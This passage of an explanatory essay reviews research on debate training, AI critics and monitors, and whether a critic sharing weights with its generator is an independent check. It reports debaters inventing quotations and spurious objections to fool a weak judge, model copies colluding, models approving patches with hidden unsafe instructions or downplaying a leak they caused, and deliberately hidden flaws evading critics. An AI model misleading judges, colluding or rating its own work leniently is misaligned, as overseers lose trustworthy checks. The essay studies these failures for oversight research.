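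Self-debate training did make the models better at weighing solutions. Liu and colleagues had five copies of a model answer a problem, read one another's solutions and answer again. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone, this procedure scored 0.6 points lower than a majority vote on the first answers. After self-debate training, it scored 4.9 points higher.

Their mathematical analysis helps explain the difference. If 60% of the copies are right and each copy adopts an answer in proportion to its popularity, then on average 60% are still right afterwards. Discussion raises that average only if the copies favour right solutions by more than their popularity. Writing p for a copy's belief in the right answer and δ for this advantage, the expected change in one round is:

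new p = old p + δ / (weight of earlier evidence + weight of new evidence)

The weight of earlier evidence grows with each round, so even a constant δ brings smaller and smaller gains. The copies also become more alike as they read the same solutions, which makes voting among them less useful. In most of the tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also trains without an answer key. Copies of a model discuss a problem, and training favours the reasoning that led to the majority's answer over the reasoning that led to the minority's. The abstract reports that individual accuracy on MathQA, a set of maths questions, rose by 21.5%. The copies cooperate rather than compete, and the reward is still for agreement among them. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on agreement can eventually make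 a model give the same answer to every question.

### Winning by persuasion

The contest between Alice and Bob was unfair even though they were equally skilled. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle error. They think fooling the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. They report that in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), the generator also improved, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

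A weaker judge made Bob more dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and kept its responses under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no reply. But she also began writing in capital letters and making accusations. Her solutions improved, but neither debater's arguments became ones a person would want to rely on.

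The model could have been a more honest critic. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained him on known answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Recognizing that a solution is wrong is a different skill from getting a judge to see it. Saunders and colleagues similarly found that models can detect flaws in summaries without stating them. In the debate itself, Bob received no reward for admitting that Alice was right, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end.

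If the judge were a third copy of the model, it would no longer be weaker than the debaters, but its verdicts could still be wrong. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that when no reference answer is available, a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. A model trained using its own verdicts can therefore learn to write answers that convince it without being correct.

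### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a careful judge and an honest opponent may be unable to expose a false argument. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. As Guan and Hou summarize it in *When Debate Fails* (2026), a dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts so that the flaw sits in one that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute.

Suppose N is the product of two secret 1000-digit primes, and Alice falsely claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these assertions is false. Bob can quickly test that N is not prime, so he knows that one of the assertions is false, but to find it he would have to factor N. If the rules make him challenge a single range, his chance of picking the right one is about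 one in a million.

Bob could work out which half was wrong in the debate about counting primes, but he cannot do so here, and perhaps Alice cannot either. Giving both debaters the same weights does not help, because Bob needs to be better at finding the flaw than Alice was at creating it. The judge could accept Bob's quick test in this case, but there may be no such test for a long economic argument or a large computer program.

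Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution. It changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks the one where she thinks his probability is most wrong.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

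Bob can now give each of the million assertions a probability of 0.999999 without having to find the flaw. Unless Alice knows where the factor is, she can't expect to prove him wrong on any range. If she does know, pointing to it would refute her own claim.

Guan and Hou list three assumptions behind the protocol's guarantees. Small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly affect whether the whole claim is true. The claim must break down, in a reasonable number of steps, into parts that the judge can check. And the estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy.

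Alice's argument violates the first assumption. If every assertion has a probability of 1, N is prime, but if each has a probability of 0.999999, N may well not be. Even if N were prime, an honest Alice who used the same argument could not count on winning. The protocol therefore protects an honest debater only when the truth can be supported by an argument that still holds when there is a tiny doubt about each of its parts. Many true claims may have such arguments, but it is hard to know in advance which ones do.

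Guan and Hou also tried to train the protocol on the QuALITY questions. They started the prover and the estimator from the same Llama model, then trained each copy separately. The debates did not become more truthful. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the two models settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the best strategies in theory and those that training finds, and argue that the models' size is not the only cause. But the models had only 1 billion parameters, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence against the protocol with capable models.

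### Whether two copies are really opposed

When a single model plays both sides of a debate, it receives reward r as Alice and 1 − r as Bob. These rewards always sum to 1, so training on the total alone would provide no learning signal. The roles oppose each other because training compares outputs within each role. Kenton and colleagues keep a debate fixed up to a certain turn and sample several responses from there. Each of Bob's critiques is then compared with his other critiques of the same solution, and those that lower Alice's reward the most receive the highest reward.

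Reward creates real opposition between the two sides more reliably than instructions do. Bob learned to attack in the same way whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice. When Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, she did so at first but ended up solving the problems, because that earned more reward. Reward also left some bad behaviour in place. When Bob's prompt told him to mislead the weak judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training because they succeeded in misleading it.

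Two copies of a model may come to argue the same position if their rewards are not opposed. Carro and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, feared that two models with a habit of truthfulness would defend the same position in different words, so they required each copy to stick to a consistent line of argument. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both copies for honesty would let them collude, since both could earn reward by supporting each other's lies.

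Two copies of a model have the same beliefs, even when they are rewarded for arguing opposite sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) states its finding in its title. If both copies believe the truth, the one defending it has an advantage, and the debate helps the judge. If they share a mistake, the copy defending the mistake has the advantage. In both cases, the judge tends to end up with the model's own opinion, presented as the winner of a debate.

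The rewards also cannot reinforce an objection that the model never makes. If no critique mentions a certain flaw, Alice can repeat it in every solution without losing a debate over it.

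## Whether a critic trained with the generator can be an independent check

In a debate between two copies of a model, a flaw that neither copy detects goes unchallenged. The same can happen when one copy writes an answer and the other only reviews it. Critique training may make the reviewer better at finding mistakes in general, but people who use it as a check need to know how often it finds the mistakes its own generator makes.

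### Skill and independence

If a generator errs on a fraction e of items and a critic misses a fraction m of those errors, then a fraction e · m of items have undetected errors. The critic is independent of the generator if it misses that generator's errors no more often than equally difficult errors from other sources. A skilled critic, which misses few of the mistakes in some standard set, can still fail this test.

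Suppose the critic misses 20% of ordinary errors, but 90% of the errors that rest on a misconception it shares with the generator.

| Per 100 items | No shared misconceptions | Half the errors shared | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's errors | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Errors from shared misconceptions | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Shared errors missed | 0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary errors missed | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
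| All errors missed | 2 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 45% | 24% |

With no shared misconceptions, two errors in 100 items get past the critic. If half the errors come from shared misconceptions, 5.5 get past, although the generator is just as accurate and the critic just as good at finding ordinary errors. The last column shows a possible effect of joint training. The generator loses reward when the critic detects a mistake, so training removes most of the ordinary errors but few of the shared ones.

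Users are better off after joint training, because 3.8 errors per 100 answers reach them instead of 5.5. But the critic's approval is now weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the critic never rejects a right answer, its approval used to lower the chance of an error from 10% to 5.8%, and now lowers it from 5% to 3.8%. A developer who tested the critic only on ordinary errors would expect it to miss one of the generator's five errors, but it misses almost four.

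Even unrelated verifiers reject fewer of a stronger generator's wrong answers, so a falling detection rate does not prove that a critic and the generator it was trained with share misconceptions. To show shared misconceptions, a researcher would have to give the same wrong answers to an unrelated critic of equal skill and find that it catches more of them.

### Checking within and across model families

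Lu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, covering 21 models and nine benchmarks. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own work than weaker solvers did. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker solvers did, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

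Training models to reason widened the difference between checking their own answers and checking those of other model families. Lu and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models, which had not had this training. The trained models solved more problems, by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. They also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work, but became considerably more useful as verifiers for other families.

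These comparisons change the generator as well as its relationship to the verifier. When a strong model checks itself, it has to find a strong generator's mistakes, which are hard for any verifier to detect. When it checks models from other families, some of the generators are weak and leave more room for improvement. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if no two models shared a misconception.

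Another test by Lu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of similarity. They measured how alike the solutions of 12 models were by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from verification was smaller. Skill could still explain part of this, because two strong models may write similar solutions just by being right more often.

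Critics from other model families may also have an advantage for reasons other than bias. If reasoning models already check their work while answering, as Lu and colleagues propose, a model from another family checks differently and can still find errors that the first check missed.

However, that would not make the model a better check on itself. The remaining errors have already passed one check by the same weights, so a second check gives the user little new information.

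### Mistakes that different models share

A verifier from another model family helps only to the extent that the two families make different mistakes. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this, because accurate models will often both be right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

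similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. For models with accuracies a and b on questions with n options, chance agreement is roughly ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1). Two models that are each 80% accurate on ten-option questions would agree 64.4% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.44. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

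Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models and two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

But faulty answer keys could explain some of it. When a key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer are marked wrong and seem to share a mistake, and such cases account for more of the apparent mistakes as models improve. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The three leading models of 2026 that checked work against lists of requirements made mostly different mistakes. The overlap in their mistakes can't be compared directly with Goel and colleagues' measure, but it suggests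 that strong models from different developers still have different weaknesses.

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). After adjustment for accuracy, all nine judges still favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Using a judge from a different developer would therefore not remove the bias entirely.

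Similarity may also limit how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with bigger gains on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before training. The smaller models supplied labels rather than critiques, but the result suggests that a generator may learn less from its critic as joint training makes the two more alike.

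All of this evidence is correlational. Goel and colleagues point out that proving that similarity causes the bias would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

### Rating an answer in the conversation that produced it

The same model can also rate the same answer differently depending on where the answer appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate software patches and actions taken on a computer. In the baseline, the patch or action appeared in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the model rated its work in the response that produced it or in a later response in the same conversation.

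For patches, Khullar and colleagues report the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one.

| Where the model rated its own patch | Chance of rating the working patch higher |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Later response in the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same response | 0.89 |

The ratings became worse at separating faulty patches from working ones because they rose more for the faulty ones. In a test with unsafe instructions hidden in the code, models were up to five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented those instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking the document itself in a simulation.

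Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias usually did not appear when models rated other models' code in the same formats, and the separation stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' work could therefore miss the problem. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

The study measures bias that comes from the conversation. It cannot detect a misconception in the model's weights, because that would affect the ratings in every condition. Moving the answer to a new conversation largely removes the bias, but any misconception remains.

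The baseline score on these patches was almost perfect, so there was little sign of shared blind spots. But Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks. On longer tasks, the computer agents in Luo and colleagues' study often missed their own mistakes.

### Flaws that a person can confirm

A critic does not need to be independent if people can confirm what it reports. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program should open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but it checks only that a file's path starts with the folder's name. The critic warns that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in seconds by trying "safedir2", whether or not the critic shares weights with the model that wrote the program.

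This is a strong reply to the worry about shared misconceptions. A critic that isn't independent of the generator finds fewer flaws, but the flaws that people confirm are still real. As long as people verify each report and otherwise check as carefully as before, even a critic that catches 24% of errors helps them, apart from the time they lose on false reports.

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI, is a good test because it started from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as the ChatGPT models whose work it checked. Its training had four main steps:

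1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code and rated their quality.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

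CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, rather than inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

But CriticGPT also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, their reviews were much more comprehensive than those they wrote without help. These edited reviews contained fewer false reports than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than reviews by people working alone. The contractors removed some false claims but left others in, so the condition that people verify each report was only partly met.

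The two sets of bugs were poorly suited to finding misconceptions that the critic shared with ChatGPT. People had inserted the first set, so those bugs did not come from anything ChatGPT misunderstood. The second set contained only ChatGPT mistakes that a person had already caught. Neither set included the mistakes that matter most for independence, which are those the model makes and people overlook.

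A further experiment did include such mistakes. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

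A related critic can evidently find flaws that a person missed, even in work like this that is mostly not code. But the comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people see flaws. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged as faulty, and reviewers may have been more inclined to agree with a criticism they had just read. Neither figure shows how many faulty answers CriticGPT missed.

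In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. Some confirmed that an AI reviewer had made a good point the human reviewers had missed. One scientist ranked an AI review above all the human ones, but found that human reviewers made points that could only come from years of experience.

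Expert confirmation of this kind supports the reply on material much harder than short programs. But it provides little evidence about independence, because the AI reviewers were not checking work by a related model.

### Flaws that the critic leaves out

The reply covers only the flaws that a critic reports. It also depends on people looking for other flaws as carefully as before, which they may not do. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

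*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study that points to the same risk. Four people read the same AI critique of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers warn that AI critiques may anchor people's judgments. One paper and four raters cannot establish this, since these raters might have agreed more closely even without the critique. But if the effect is real, everyone who reads a critique could miss a flaw it leaves out, and adding reviewers would help less than it seems to.

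The critic's omissions matter more if a model has a reason to hide a flaw, for instance because its training rewarded work that only looked right. An accidental error may be of any kind, so a critic that catches 80% of errors has a good chance of catching it. But a deliberately hidden flaw will tend to be a kind the critic misses. The critic's average detection rate is then a poor guide, and the flaw might get through every time.

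Sharing weights with the generator makes the critic a less reliable check in two ways. The generator can use what would convince itself to predict what will convince the critic. And if the same training shaped both roles, the critic may have the same reason as the generator not to mention a serious flaw. It could still report several real but minor faults, and people who confirmed those would trust it more.

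Leniency between related models does not prove such a motive. Khullar and colleagues found failures that resemble collusion in models they think are very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that this kind of failure can occur without deliberate deception, and that observing it is not decisive evidence of deception.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to have the critic read the answer in a new conversation. This requires only enough computing power to process the text again, and Khullar and colleagues' results support it well. The remaining remedies try to reduce misconceptions in the model's weights.

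A developer can train the critic as a separate model from the same starting weights. This requires a second training run, but that run can take a modest amount of computing power. CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues estimate, by rough extrapolation, that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training to match the critic at finding inserted bugs.

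That is good evidence that separate critique training can improve skill with few resources. The evidence that it makes the critic independent is weak. Both models retain what they learned in pre-training, including the mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that checking by another model in the same family brought only slightly larger gains than self-checking, even though models of different sizes in a family probably differ more than two checkpoints of one model.

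Using a critic from another company means paying for each check and sharing work that may be confidential. There is better evidence that this helps, because Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the critic and generator came from different model families. Differences between the generators may explain part of those gains, though.

Such a critic could be worth using even if it is less skilled. Suppose it shares two of the generator's five errors and misses 40% of ordinary errors, while the jointly trained critic in the example shares four and misses 20%. The less skilled critic would then miss an average of 1.8 shared errors and 1.2 ordinary ones, or 3.0 in total, compared with 3.8 for the jointly trained critic. But if the trend Goel and colleagues found continues, models will share more errors as they improve, even when they come from different developers.

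A critic can learn to catch errors that come from a misconception it shares with the generator if someone without that misconception labels them. If such labels cut the jointly trained critic's miss rate on shared errors from 90% to 50%, 2.2 errors would get through instead of 3.8.

McAleese and colleagues provide some support for this. Critics trained without human-inserted bugs performed much worse, probably because raters agreed less about critiques without a known bug to refer to. Shao and colleagues relied on mathematicians' grades to start their proof verifier. These results show that outside labels improve a critic's skill, but neither team tested whether the labels removed misconceptions that the critic shared with the generator.

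Labels also take a lot of human time to produce where no program can supply them. McAleese and colleagues collected theirs over several months, and expert grading of proofs has taken hundreds of hours. Human labels can correct only the misconceptions that the labellers can recognise.

People can spot-check the critic by reviewing a random sample of the answers it approved. In the example, about 3.8% of approved answers are wrong after joint training. A person who checked 400 approved answers and recognised every error would find about 15, and could conclude that the true error rate was probably between 2% and 6%. This would take more than 300 hours if each answer took 50 minutes, the time contractors took to review code.

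Spot checks by people measure what the critic misses, which none of the other remedies does, though they don't fix the critic. They work poorly for rare flaws. To be 95% confident that fewer than one approved answer in 1,000 has a certain flaw, a person would have to check about 3,000 answers and find the flaw in none of them. Checkers should also judge each answer before reading the critique, which could otherwise anchor them.

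The sample has to come from the answers the critic approved, not from those it flagged. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further automated review. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and because the system selects them, people can learn little from them about the problems it fails to flag.

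In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had already become the constraint on development at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code.

### An index that Claude models rate

Anthropic also uses its own models to measure how much of its research those models do. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's share of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

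Anthropic's models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A Claude model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or miss some of what a person contributed. Either mistake would make the index too high, while others could make it too low. A constant bias would affect the index's level more than its trend, but a change in the rating model could affect the trend too. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

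No published evidence shows that the ratings are wrong. Anthropic could check them as it could any other critic's, by having another developer's model rate the same records and having people who know the projects rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they can monitor such measurements.

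METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has carried out an outside check of a related claim. Anthropic assessed the risks from automated research in an August 2026 report, and gave METR a private version along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. An outside evaluator with access to private evidence can thus add to a company's self-assessment.

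Evaluators with this kind of access cannot publish everything they see, because a company will not want its competitors to learn it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. The public therefore has an outside opinion but cannot confirm the reasons for it the way a programmer can confirm a bug.
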